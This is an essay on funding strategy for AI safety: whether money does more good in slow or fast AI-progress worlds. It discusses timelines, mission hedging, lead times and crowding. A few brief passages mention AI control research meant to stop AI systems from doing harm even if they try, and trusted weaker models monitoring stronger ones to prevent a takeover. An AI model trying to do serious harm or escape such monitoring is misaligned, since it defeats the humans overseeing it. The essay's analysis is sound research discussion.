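# Does money for AI safety do more good if AI progress is slow?

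## The question a safety funder faces

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing harm on a large scale. It includes technical research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, policy work, training for new researchers and talks between states. Companies and governments pay for some of it, as do charitable foundations and rich individuals, who have to plan their spending without knowing when the most powerful systems will arrive.

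A foundation with $100 million in unspent money for AI safety could hold shares in AI developers and chipmakers, which would probably rise sharply if AI advanced quickly. Or it could hold assets that do well if the boom disappoints and powerful AI comes late; the crudest way is to bet against those same shares. Either choice would leave the foundation with more money in one future than in the other, so it needs to know in which future a dollar does more good. Knowing this would also help it choose grants. Funding doctoral students makes sense if they have time to graduate and do some research before the critical systems exist, but much less sense if those systems are eighteen months away.

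Some funders think money for AI safety does more good if AI progress is slow, because research fields, institutions and treaties take years to pay off. Others think an early funder's money will hardly matter if progress is slow, because many governments, AI companies and large philanthropies will be working on the same problems.

### Timelines, takeoff and leverage

An AI timeline is the time left until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI able to change civilisation. People define that threshold differently. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets it at AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chooses this point because most plans need to produce results before it, and the upheaval would probably disrupt any due to finish later.

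Transformative AI arrives roughly ten or more years from now in a slow world and within about three years in a fast one. Some people think the futures in between matter most.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed is separate from the length of the timeline, which is how long AI takes to reach human level. AI might need fifteen more years to match human researchers and then far surpass them within a few months, leaving funders almost no time to react despite the long period they had to prepare. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judges that the latest evidence strongly suggests AI will soon automate all of AI research, but only moderately suggests that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

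Leverage here means the good done by one more unit of money or labour in a given world, not borrowing to invest. It usually falls as spending rises, because funders tend to take the best opportunities first. Economists call this diminishing returns. Crowding is the same effect from a single funder's point of view, where the value of their next dollar drops as other people spend on the same problem.

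If every doubling of total spending on AI safety brings the same amount of progress, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. With $500 million in the field in a fast world and $5 billion in a slow one, an extra dollar would do a tenth as much in the slow world. The extra years would have to make money ten times as productive to make up the difference. They might, because lead time, the delay between paying for something and its having an effect, can reduce a grant's value to zero in a fast world and barely reduce it in a slow one. Much of the disagreement between funders is about whether lead time matters more than diminishing returns.

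### A hedge in two worlds

The idea of choosing investments to suit a charitable purpose comes from work on endowments. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2015) asked how a foundation should invest in a firm whose business runs against the foundation's mission. Roth Tran showed that buying more shares can be better than the familiar answer of selling them if the firm's returns rise with the activity the foundation is fighting, because the foundation then has more money when it most needs it. A climate charity might hold oil shares for this reason. Roth Tran called this strategy mission hedging, both there and in the published version, *Philanthropic Endowment Investments in Objectionable Firms* (2019). More generally, mission hedging means holding investments that pay most in the scenarios where the investor's charitable money does most good.

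For the foundation with $100 million, let a slow and a fast world be equally likely, and let a dollar do one unit of good in the fast world and two in the slow one. Asset F grows to $150 million in the fast world and shrinks to $50 million in the slow one. Asset S does the opposite. Both have an expected value of $100 million. The expected good, in millions of units, comes out differently:

- Asset F: ½ × 150 × 1 + ½ × 50 × 2 = 125
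- Asset S: ½ × 50 × 1 + ½ × 150 × 2 = 175

So the foundation does 40% more good with S than with F, on the same average wealth. Cash, worth $100 million in either world, would give 150. In general, expected good equals average wealth times average leverage, plus the covariance of the two (how far they rise and fall together). Here the first part is 100 × 1.5 = 150, and the covariance adds 25 for S and subtracts 25 for F. If a dollar did twice as much good in the fast world instead, F would do more good than S.

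In practice, a foundation big enough to run into diminishing returns on its own spending gains less. If good rises with the square root of the money spent, S beats F by about 20%. Assuming equal expected returns is also generous. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, an essay that lists AI safety among the most promising uses of the idea, accepts that an investor who simply maximised returns would end up with more money. The available shares may also follow AI progress only loosely, and a windfall in a fast world has to arrive early enough for someone to spend it.

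Roth Tran's language of need can also mislead a safety funder. A fast world may well be more dangerous and so need more help, but a dollar achieves little there if nobody can turn it into useful safety work in the months available. The hedge should pay off most in the worlds where a dollar does the most good, which may or may not be the most dangerous ones.

### Four separate questions

People arguing about whether AI progress will be slow or fast tend to mix up four questions: how likely each world is, what a dollar achieves in each, when a funder should spend, and whether slower AI would be better overall. The dispute over safety money is about the second question, and people can agree on its answer while disagreeing about the other three.

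Likelihood causes the most confusion. In his essay for Forethought, Ord observes that people who talk a lot about AI arriving in a few years often don't think this is the most likely outcome. They think it is likely enough to take seriously, and important if true. More conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely, but they don't weight the possibilities by importance or leverage. On Ord's own forecast, both groups are right.

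When to spend is also a separate question from leverage. A funder convinced that money does the most good if AI progress is slow might still spend it all this year, because a research field that has to be mature by 2040 needs its first students soon. Another funder with the same view might invest the money and wait for better opportunities.

Someone can strongly prefer slower AI progress and still expect a dollar to do less good in a slow world. Extra years might make the world safer because so many other people use them to reduce the risk, which would leave less for the next dollar to do.

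### How fast AI is moving in late 2026

Much of the current evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. For the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found some abilities still improving exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports this from coverage in MIT Technology Review.

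The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The measure also favours software work with answers that a computer can check. When AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Still, the models have improved at this task, from clearly below METR's bar a year ago to borderline above it.

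In early November, METR published a separate investigation of AI progress inside the company Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at the company advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders cannot check all of this because the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative.

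The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the Anthropic findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to expert ability in every other field, because systems may have to wait for data from the outside world. That is a good reason to doubt a date as early as 2027, but a much weaker reason to expect a wait of ten years.

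### How far the forecasts diverge

Other forecasters give far later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. It asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least nine-tenths of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' median probabilities gives, very roughly, a one-in-five chance by 2039.

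This bar is about as high as the AI Futures Project's, so the gap of two decades is mostly real disagreement and only partly a matter of definitions. But the panel answered six months before METR's November findings, and its forecast for a much nearer date was too slow. Its experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to be about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model measured just over three hours in May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found underestimates nearly everywhere, with superforecasters among the worst. Underestimating progress over the next eighteen months doesn't prove that anyone is wrong about 2050, but it does count against treating the panel's date as the safe, sober estimate.

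Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. That implies about a 10% chance of a fast world and a somewhat better than even chance of a slow one. Ord defends the width of the range by arguing that well-informed people still disagree and that many of them are very unsure themselves. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures update and one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, still gave a 10% chance that AI would take more than 25 years to match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

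The meaning of "long timelines" has also changed. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that, before ChatGPT, short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive within 30. Many who defend long timelines now say 10 to 20 years. Any argument that money does more good in a slow world therefore has to assume that the money has only a decade or two to take effect. Work that needs half a century to produce results would come too late even in most slow worlds.

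Betting on a slow world can also make sense when that world is unlikely. Suppose markets put its chance at one in five and the foundation agrees. A fairly priced asset that pays out only in the slow world then returns $5 for each dollar, and one that pays out only in the fast world returns $1.25. If money does twice as much good in the slow world, a dollar in the slow asset yields 0.2 × 5 × 2 = 2 units of expected good, compared with 0.8 × 1.25 × 1 = 1 for the fast asset. The probabilities cancel because the prices already reflect them, so the comparison depends only on how much good a dollar does in each world.

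Grants aren't priced this way. A doctoral programme costs the same whether or not its graduates are likely to arrive in time. If the chance of slow progress is one in five, a grant that helps only in the slow world therefore has to do more than four times as much good there as a rival grant would do in the fast one. With Ord's odds, a grant that helps only in the fast world has to do at least five times as much good as one that helps only in the slow world. This is part of why Ord thinks people in AI safety underrate projects that need five years or more.

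## The case that money does more good in slow worlds

The case for slow worlds starts from projects that take years to pay off. Put as strongly as possible, it runs like this:

1. Some of the best projects in AI safety take longer to pay off than a fast world lasts.
2. Many of them keep growing once they are under way, so their returns rise with the time left before transformative AI.
3. Money can buy such projects on a large scale.
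4. Other funders would not have paid for them anyway.
5. So a dollar does more good in a slow world.

A slow world also leaves time for almost everything that works in a fast one. A funder with twelve years can still pay for a one-year research project, and can found a research institute as well. Extra time alone therefore can't make a dollar less useful. If a dollar does less good in a slow world, it must be because other funders have taken the best opportunities, there is less risk left to remove, or circumstances have changed and the old projects no longer suit them.

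Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. Toby Ord relies on the points about lead times and growth, and accepts that AI safety will probably be less neglected later. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* also starts from lead times, then adds reasons about politics and the value of the future. The point about money comes from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), where William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that a field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars if it has no time to start organisations or train people. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, instead suspects that fast worlds may be beyond help. The weakest of the four premises is that other funders would leave the slow-world projects unfunded, because none of these writers shows that they would.

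### Projects that need five years or more

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord lists kinds of work that can do a lot of good, but only after some years. They include founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, finishing a PhD, training promising students, changing career, and rising through a government department to a position of real influence. Ord thinks quicker options would do more good than most of these over the next three years. Over longer periods, the slow projects can do far more good than the quick ones, because they bring in people who bring in others.

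Ord's main example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to the world's poorest. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that its impact is thousands of times what he would have achieved by donating alone. His other example is AI governance, a term he had to ask the meaning of when Allan Dafoe described the idea to him ten years ago. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for their advice.

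Ord picked these examples because they succeeded. Many new organisations never grow, and a funder choosing among proposals has to average the failures in with the successes. Giving What We Can has also had seventeen years, while Ord's median forecast puts transformative AI only about twelve years away. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he responds to the worry about time by saying that dozens of people were already working together on the idea five years after he first had it.

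Growth of this kind could make leverage rise with the length of the timeline. A grant might train ten researchers in a field that doubles every three years. If the growth is due to the grant, it has produced 20 researchers after three years and 160 after twelve. If the field would have grown just as fast without it, the grant has only brought ten people in a little earlier.

Much of Ord's list describes what a person might do with a career, and money can buy some of it more easily than the rest. A foundation can pay for doctoral places, teaching and the first years of a new institute, but it can't promote a civil servant. A slow world could therefore be an excellent place for a patient twenty-five-year-old to build a career but only a fairly good place to spend another $100 million.

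### The book calculation

After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, Ord assumed there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave this concern too much weight. A book takes about five years to have real impact. The author has to plan it, win a contract and write it, the publisher takes about a year to bring it out, and readers need another year or more to act on it. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have had otherwise.

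In general terms:

expected value = V × P(T > L)

Here V is the good the project does if it finishes in time, T is the time until transformative AI, and L is the project's lead time. A project that finishes almost at once loses almost none of its expected value to the risk of being too late. A slower project does more expected good if its V is more than 1/P(T > L) times as large, which is 1.25 times for Ord's book. Differences between projects are often much bigger than that. In the interview, Ord compares the 20% loss with a tenfold gain from drawing many more people into a subject, which would still make the slower project eight times better. Wiblin (2026) summarises the point in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* by saying that a five-year project might lose even half its value and still be easily the better choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

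How much value a long project loses depends heavily on the forecast. As Ord reported in July, Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution had a median about four years away and a 90% chance of arrival within fourteen years. A four-year project would then keep half its value, so it would have to be twice as good as a quick one to match it. A fourteen-year project would keep a tenth and would have to be ten times as good. The AI Futures Project's November update, which gives roughly even odds for 2028, implies a larger loss, with a five-year project keeping less than half its value. That loss is serious, but an unusually good project could make up for it.

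The formula treats every project that finishes in time as equally valuable, however narrowly it beats the deadline. A book published six months before transformative AI has six months to influence anyone. A better version would let V depend on the time remaining:

expected value = sum over t of P(T = t) × V(t − L)

A project has no value if transformative AI arrives before it is ready, and its value grows the later AI arrives after that. Suppose an institute takes five years to build and then does one unit of good a year. If transformative AI arrives in year six, the institute will have done one unit of good. If it arrives in year fifteen, the institute will have done ten. If the two dates are equally likely, ten-elevenths of the institute's expected value comes from the later one. The simpler formula, though meant to defend slow projects, counts both dates as full successes and so understates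 how much these projects depend on slow AI progress.

Another omission favours fast worlds. Ord points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work is more valuable today, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. If scarcity triples the value of a quick project, Ord's book has to be 3.75 times as good as that project would otherwise have been, instead of 1.25 times. The interviewer raised a similar objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks most people should focus on short timelines because work there has more leverage. Ord largely agreed, and accepted that the 20% loss leaves too much out. He still thinks the objection fits some people much better than others. For example, someone with a good chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 shouldn't give it up just because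 theorists do better work on near-term problems.

Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after they took AI timelines into account.

An investor comparing leverage in slow and fast worlds can ignore the 80%, because the book keeps its full value in the slow one. But a hedge against slow progress may pay only after progress has visibly slowed. If that happens in 2031 and transformative AI comes in 2040, the foundation gets the money with nine years left. It can still commission the book, but it is too late to train the students who would have been running the field by then.

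### Later governments and better futures

Some steps have to happen in order. Delaney suggests that movements that grow exponentially and certain international agreements may be examples, and notes that nobody can rush community building at the end. If governments need years of talks before they will sign a treaty, money that arrives in the final year buys very little.

The politics of AI safety may also become more favorable. Delaney suggests that advocates who consider the Trump administration unusually unlikely to accept AI safety rules may do better by planning for a later government. Ord adds that transformative AI in 2035 would arrive two presidential terms after the current one, possibly amid double-digit unemployment and widespread public anger about AI. By then, slowing AI down might win votes.

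Ord sees this as a reason to spend early. A treaty delaying superintelligence would need diplomatic groundwork, and it would be much easier to win support for one if researchers could offer another route to the benefits of AI. He points to Yoshua Bengio's project, which is looking for approaches to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with stronger guarantees than current methods give. If that work is well advanced when governments become interested in a treaty, they can delay dangerous systems and still expect to benefit from the technology later. If nobody has done it, they may think a delay means giving up those benefits for good, and may decide to take the risk instead.

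But ten more years could also make things worse, so the political argument is weaker than it looks. Ord mentions that American export controls might push China into building a stronger chip industry, that the West could lose access to Taiwan's factories, and that people who warned about AI might lose credibility as their predicted dates pass. National projects could also replace the companies that safety researchers now know well. These risks count against paying for campaigns built around today's politicians and companies, but much less against training people who could advise whoever is in charge.

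Delaney's other reason is that each percentage point of risk removed may save something more valuable in a slow world. This would be true if most of the value at stake lies in the very best futures, and people are more likely to reach those if they have longer to prepare. But Delaney also notes that autocracies, notably China, may be more likely to lead AI development if it takes longer, which would make the future worse.

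Delaney gives all these reasons but still finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, meaning the date by which one sees a 30% chance that the AI in question will have arrived. On the Kokotajlo forecast in Ord's essay, that would be around 2028 or 2029.

### If fast worlds are nearly hopeless

Krueger made his suggestion while discussing whether safety researchers should work in universities or industry. He thought it plausible that humanity simply fails if AI comes very soon, and that somewhat longer timelines offer more opportunity to help. He also suspected that people focus on whichever timelines seem most likely without asking where their work would help, so short timelines may be less neglected than they seem.

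Ord similarly thinks that the professionals already working on AI risk hedge strongly against advanced AI arriving early and may even be betting on it, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they do. He thinks governments make the opposite mistake. Delaney wants someone to measure how the safety community divides its effort between timelines. Without that measurement, Krueger's remark about neglect is only a reasonable suspicion.

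The idea that fast worlds are hopeless leads to a separate argument, known as playing to your outs. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly gains nothing by losing more slowly, so they should work out which cards, called outs, could still win the game and play as though one of them will turn up. Delaney applies this to timelines, arguing that if catastrophe is very likely, humanity may survive mostly in slow worlds, so effort should go there.

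The mathematics comes from an S-shaped curve. Let x measure how favourable the situation is, and let the chance of success be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic curve. Its slope at probability p is p(1 − p), so it is steepest at 50% and nearly flat near 0% and 100%. Ladish quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who places humanity in the "basement of the logistic success curve", where even doubling the chance of survival leaves it at about 0%.

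Suppose a grant raises the odds of success by a tenth wherever it is spent, so that odds of 1 to 99 become 1.1 to 99.

| Position on the curve | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| Near the top | 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 |

If fast worlds are near the bottom and slow worlds are in the middle, the grant does about 24 times as much good in a slow world. That advantage can outweigh a lot of crowding. If the slow world had ten times as much money, the same grant might shift the odds there only a tenth as far, but it would still add about 0.25 points, two and a half times the gain in the fast world.

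The result reverses if the chance of success in the fast world starts at 10%. The grant then adds 0.9 percentage points there, compared with 0.25 in the crowded slow world. So the argument holds only if fast worlds are close to lost, and nobody can measure whether the chance of success in them is 1% or 10%.

Someone who puts fast worlds near the middle of the curve and slow ones near the top gets the opposite answer: 2.4 points in fast worlds against 0.4 in slow ones, before allowing for crowding. Greenblatt's reasons fit this picture. *Timelines to what?* summarizes his argument that people preparing for early AI probably know which countries and companies will build it, what methods they will use and which political leaders will be in power, so they can aim their work more precisely. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely overall should expect much of the remaining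 danger to lie in unusually fast worlds.

A pessimist who is unsure also has less reason to give up on fast worlds than the bottom row of the curve suggests. Suppose a fast world has a four in five chance of starting at 1% and a one in five chance of starting at 50%. The expected gain from the grant is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.4, or about 0.56 points, which is more than five times the gain if fast worlds were certain to start at 1%. The one in five chance of starting at 50% contributes 0.48 of those points.

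Ladish warns people to look for a real way to win and not to assume an unlikely scenario because it is comfortable. A funder who bets on slow progress because fast progress is too grim to plan for would be making that mistake. Ladish's examples include policies that might allow more time, and funders have to pay for those while AI still seems to be moving fast.

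## The case that slow worlds will be crowded

In December 2026, a slow world and a fast world look the same, so a foundation that pays for a year of research gets the same researchers and the same papers in either. If that work is worth less in the slow world, it is because of what other people do later. Somebody else will probably do the same research in time if there are fifteen years to go, but probably not if there are only two.

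People who expect crowding add up all the effort that goes into AI safety before transformative AI arrives, and ask how much one more dollar adds to it. A slow world has more years of spending, and probably more spending in each year, because governments and companies will worry more as AI becomes more capable. An early dollar is therefore a smaller share of the total.

### A thousand times as much effort

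Krueger made his remark about hopeless fast worlds in September 2022, in a follow-up to the essay *AI x-risk reduction*. One reader replied that if the safety community kept growing at its current pace, total effort might be almost 1,000 times as great in a world with 20 years left as in a world with five.

To check this, let x be the factor by which yearly effort grows over five years. Twenty years contain four five-year blocks, each x times as large as the one before, so

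20-year total ÷ 5-year total = 1 + x + x² + x³

Getting close to 1,000 requires an x of about 9.5, which means growth of 57% a year for two decades. About 400 people worked on AI safety full time in 2022, so growth at that rate would bring the number to more than three million by 2042.

| Growth in yearly effort | 20-year total compared with 5-year total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
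| 25% | 42 times |
| 40% | 191 times |
| 57% | 970 times |

Forethought's note by MacAskill and Taylor estimates that effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's early funding, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. The number of staff at AI safety organisations grew faster, by 40% a year, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. But a curve fitted to technical staff alone since 2010 gives only 21% a year. A gap of between 10 and 200 times is more plausible than one of 1,000 times.

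The reader who proposed the 1,000 also ended up with a smaller number. For each decade of delay, this reader divided the value of work by 20 for crowding, then doubled it because extra time makes the problem easier to solve, leaving a tenth. Someone else in the discussion guessed a third to a fifth. A factor of 20 per decade matches growth of about 31% a year.

Getting from effort to leverage requires another assumption. Suppose nobody knows how much work AI safety needs, even to the nearest factor of ten, as in some of Owen Cotton-Barratt's models of research. Every doubling of effort is then equally likely to solve the problem, so a thousand times as much effort means a thousandth of the leverage. Someone could avoid this conclusion by claiming to know that the problem needs, say, at least 50 times what a fast world will spend, so that everything spent there is wasted. Krueger's reader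 thought this took too much confidence about how hard alignment is. That seems right, though the claim is stronger when it rests on a specific step that can't be done in three years than when it rests on general pessimism.

*Timelines to what?* uses much milder weights. It counts work in worlds before 2029 as three times as valuable as work in worlds between 2029 and 2036, and work in worlds after 2036 as a third as valuable as in that middle period, so the largest gap is ninefold. The weights come from a 2024 staff survey at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, though the survey asked a slightly different question. Even these weights change a plan a great deal. Greenblatt expects about 15% of what matters in decisions about AI to fall before 2029 and 40% after 2036. The weights raise the early share to 44% and cut the late share to 13%. The essay says the weights may be totally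 wrong.

### Five hundred workers and two deadlines

In a thought experiment from 2023, slow worlds are crowded even though the number of people working on AI safety stays at 500. Transformative AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal probability. How should the 500 people divide their time?

An even split of the group's work before 2033 favors the later deadline. The group has 5,000 person-years to use before 2033. If it gives half to each deadline and AI doesn't arrive in 2033, all 500 people then spend another ten years on the later one. The 2043 world therefore gets 7,500 person-years, compared with 2,500 for the 2033 world. To give both deadlines equal effort, the group has to spend its whole first decade on 2033.

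If every doubling of effort brings the same progress, splitting the effort equally between the deadlines is also the best plan when they are equally likely. More generally, each deadline should get a share of the 10,000 person-years equal to its probability. Suppose arrival in 2033 has only a 30% chance, so the slow world is more than twice as likely. The 2033 deadline should still get 3,000 person-years, which is 60% of the first decade's effort.

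The result depends on how far apart the deadlines are. If the later deadline were 2038, the total would be 7,500 person-years, and at even odds the group would spend a quarter of the first decade on it.

This advice suits workers better than foundations. A researcher who spends 2027 on urgent problems can still work in 2034, but a foundation that spends its $100 million in 2027 no longer has it. The foundation can also save its money for later, which a researcher can't do with a year of work. If a foundation's endowment is fixed, any crowding in slow worlds has to come from other people.

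The example also treats an hour of work in 2040 as a full replacement for an hour in 2025. That may be true for running experiments, but someone who needs fifteen years of experience by 2043 has to start by 2028, when the group is still giving all its time to the earlier deadline.

### Drawing ideas from an urn

In another version of the argument, research is like drawing ideas from an urn, where any draw might be the idea that makes AI safe. Researchers start with the most promising ideas, so later draws are worth less on average. In a slow world many draws remain, and someone else may well find the crucial idea before the deadline, in which case finding it today only brings the discovery forward.

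Suppose other people have a 10% chance each year of finding a particular idea. The chance that they still haven't found it is 81% after two years in a fast world and 21% after fifteen years in a slow one. Paying for the discovery now is therefore about four times as likely to produce something others wouldn't have found in time if the world is fast. If the search effort also grows by 25% a year, somebody else is practically certain to find the idea within fifteen years.

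But if the idea is so unfashionable that others have only a 1% chance of finding it each year, and their effort stays constant, the figures are 98% and 86%, and the fast world has almost no advantage. A funder worried about crowding could therefore pay for research that few others would support. This works only if the funder can tell which neglected ideas are good, which is hard.

An idea that others would have found later may still be worth finding early, because researchers can build on it in the meantime. The urn leaves this out because each draw is independent of earlier ones.

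### Most of the danger may be in fast worlds

In a March 2026 reply to Ord, Greenblatt adds that fast worlds are riskier. He thinks most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds, although he says this depends on his views about the risks and about which work is best. Delaney uses "firefighting" for the related point that optimists should expect most of the danger to be in unusually fast worlds, perhaps half of it in the fastest fifth.

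If the overall risk is 10%, half of it would lie in the fastest fifth of worlds if the risk were 25% there and 6.25% in all the others, since each group would then contribute five percentage points. A pessimist who puts the overall risk at 50% can't think half of it lies in the fastest fifth, because the risk there would have to be 125%.

There are good reasons to expect more risk when AI progresses quickly. MacAskill and Taylor argue that the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted AI models to monitor and train stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities jump. They also associate short timelines with fast takeoff. But they mention that today's AI may be unusually safe because it gains a deep understanding of human values from human writing. Over a longer period, developers might switch to methods without that advantage.

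Even if fast worlds are much more dangerous, a funder needs to know how much of the danger a dollar can remove. Suppose a $10 million grant removes one-hundredth of the risk in either world. It lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points in the fast world and 0.06 in the slow one, so it does about four times as much good in the fast world. Now suppose the grant can remove only one-thousandth of the risk in the fast world because there is so little time. It then lowers the risk there by 0.025 points, and does about two and a half times as much good in the slow world.

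Grantmakers can also easily count the probability of fast worlds twice. The claim that half of all danger lies in those worlds already accounts for how unlikely they are, so a grantmaker who starts from it shouldn't multiply by their probability again.

### Work that carries over

Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, and rarely to do much harm in that case. He thinks that, in practice, work aimed at long timelines helps less if timelines are short. Research on supervising AI systems, rules for AI companies and American regulation all seem useful either way, because people will still want them if transformative AI takes until 2040. But a programme for high-school students does very little if transformative AI arrives before they finish university.

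Delaney similarly argues that people who prepare for a fast world and turn out to be wrong have time to make another plan, while people who prepare for a slow one may find out too late. The exception is work that takes a long time, such as community building. Technical research also carries over less well if AI developers abandon current methods, since findings about today's models might then be of little use for understanding the new ones.

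Transfer is a good reason to aim early grants at fast worlds, but it says little about where money does more good. Consider two grants of the same size:

| Grant | Good done in a fast world | Good done in a slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at fast worlds | 10 | 8 |
| Aimed at slow worlds | 2 | 12 |

At even odds, the grant aimed at fast worlds does 9 units of expected good and the grant aimed at slow worlds does 7. The fast-world grant does more expected good as long as the chance of a fast world is above one in three. But a funder who knew which world was coming could do 12 units of good in the slow one and only 10 in the fast one. On these numbers, the foundation should make the fast-world grant today and also hold investments that pay off if AI progress is slow.

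Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much effort should go to improving the future in ways other than preventing catastrophe, and that this work has more leverage in slow worlds. He doesn't currently agree with either claim, but describes himself as very uncertain.

### Whether the later money comes, and what it buys

Slow worlds will be crowded in the way that matters only if other people fund AI safety and their money pays for the work that an early funder would have paid for.

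There is already evidence that outsiders are entering AI safety. In 2019, three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted a total of nine AI safety papers. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. Known safety organisations or funders backed five of the nine papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved. Most of the growth seems to have come from people whom specialist funders didn't pay.

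However, the newcomers haven't spread evenly across problems. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Only nine were on control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. Counting conference papers misses a lot of safety research, including reports and blog posts, so control is probably less neglected than this. Still, a hundred times as many papers doesn't necessarily mean a hundred times as much work on every problem.

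Suppose the field spends $1 billion before the deadline in a fast world and $30 billion in a slow one. If all the money funds the same work, an extra dollar does a thirtieth as much good in the slow world as in the fast one. If only a fifth of the additional $29 billion funds that work, the early funder is competing with $6.8 billion, and an extra dollar does about a seventh as much good. Longer lead times could offset a sevenfold gap much more easily than a thirtyfold one.

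The expected money for AI safety may also not arrive. Forethought's description of slower timelines includes a possible AI winter, a period of disappointment in which the value of AI companies might crash. Donors who made their fortunes from those companies would then have less to give, and slow progress would have made AI safety seem less urgent to other people.

Uncertainty about total funding in a slow world raises the expected value of a dollar there. Say a slow world has an even chance of ending up with $30 billion or only $2 billion in total. Averaging the value of a dollar in each case gives ½ × 1/30 + ½ × 1/2, so a dollar does about 0.27 times as much good as in the fast world. About 94% of that comes from the case in which the other funders stay away. Calculating from the average total of $16 billion would understate the dollar's value, putting it at a sixteenth of its value in the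 fast world.

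## The view that leverage peaks in between

If lead times make money less useful when AI progress is fast, and crowding makes it less useful when progress is slow, money may do the most good somewhere in between. MacAskill and Taylor reach roughly this conclusion for funders in a Forethought research note from January 2026, though they recommend different dates for other people. They call the note rough and say they aren't very confident in its methods.

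### Three dates for automated AI research

The note compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. AI would reach Ord's threshold for transformative AI somewhat later in each. The 2027 scenario is therefore fast, the 2045 scenario is very slow, and the 2035 scenario is near the faster end of what counts as slow.

If the date is 2027, MacAskill and Taylor expect one of today's leading American companies to get there first. Better software would probably drive a fast takeoff, with no binding treaty or large American programme of safety research in place. One company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that nobody else could resist that company or government. By 2035 the United States would probably still lead, but China might have overtaken it, and society would have had a decade to get used to AI at or above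 today's level. By 2045 the two countries would be about equally likely to lead.

They also expect takeoff to be slower if AI comes later. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software is the quickest of these to improve, and AI will probably automate that work first. If better software is enough to drive takeoff, it will happen early and fast, but otherwise it will happen later and more slowly because progress will have to wait for chip factories to expand.

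Kokotajlo once guessed the opposite. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (kokotajlod, 2020), he asked whether people should favour plans for short or long timelines. He suspected that if advanced AI arrived late, it would more likely come from a new insight, with plenty of powerful hardware ready to run it. His guess fits a future in which current methods stall and something better replaces them, whereas Forethought's picture fits one in which they keep improving gradually.

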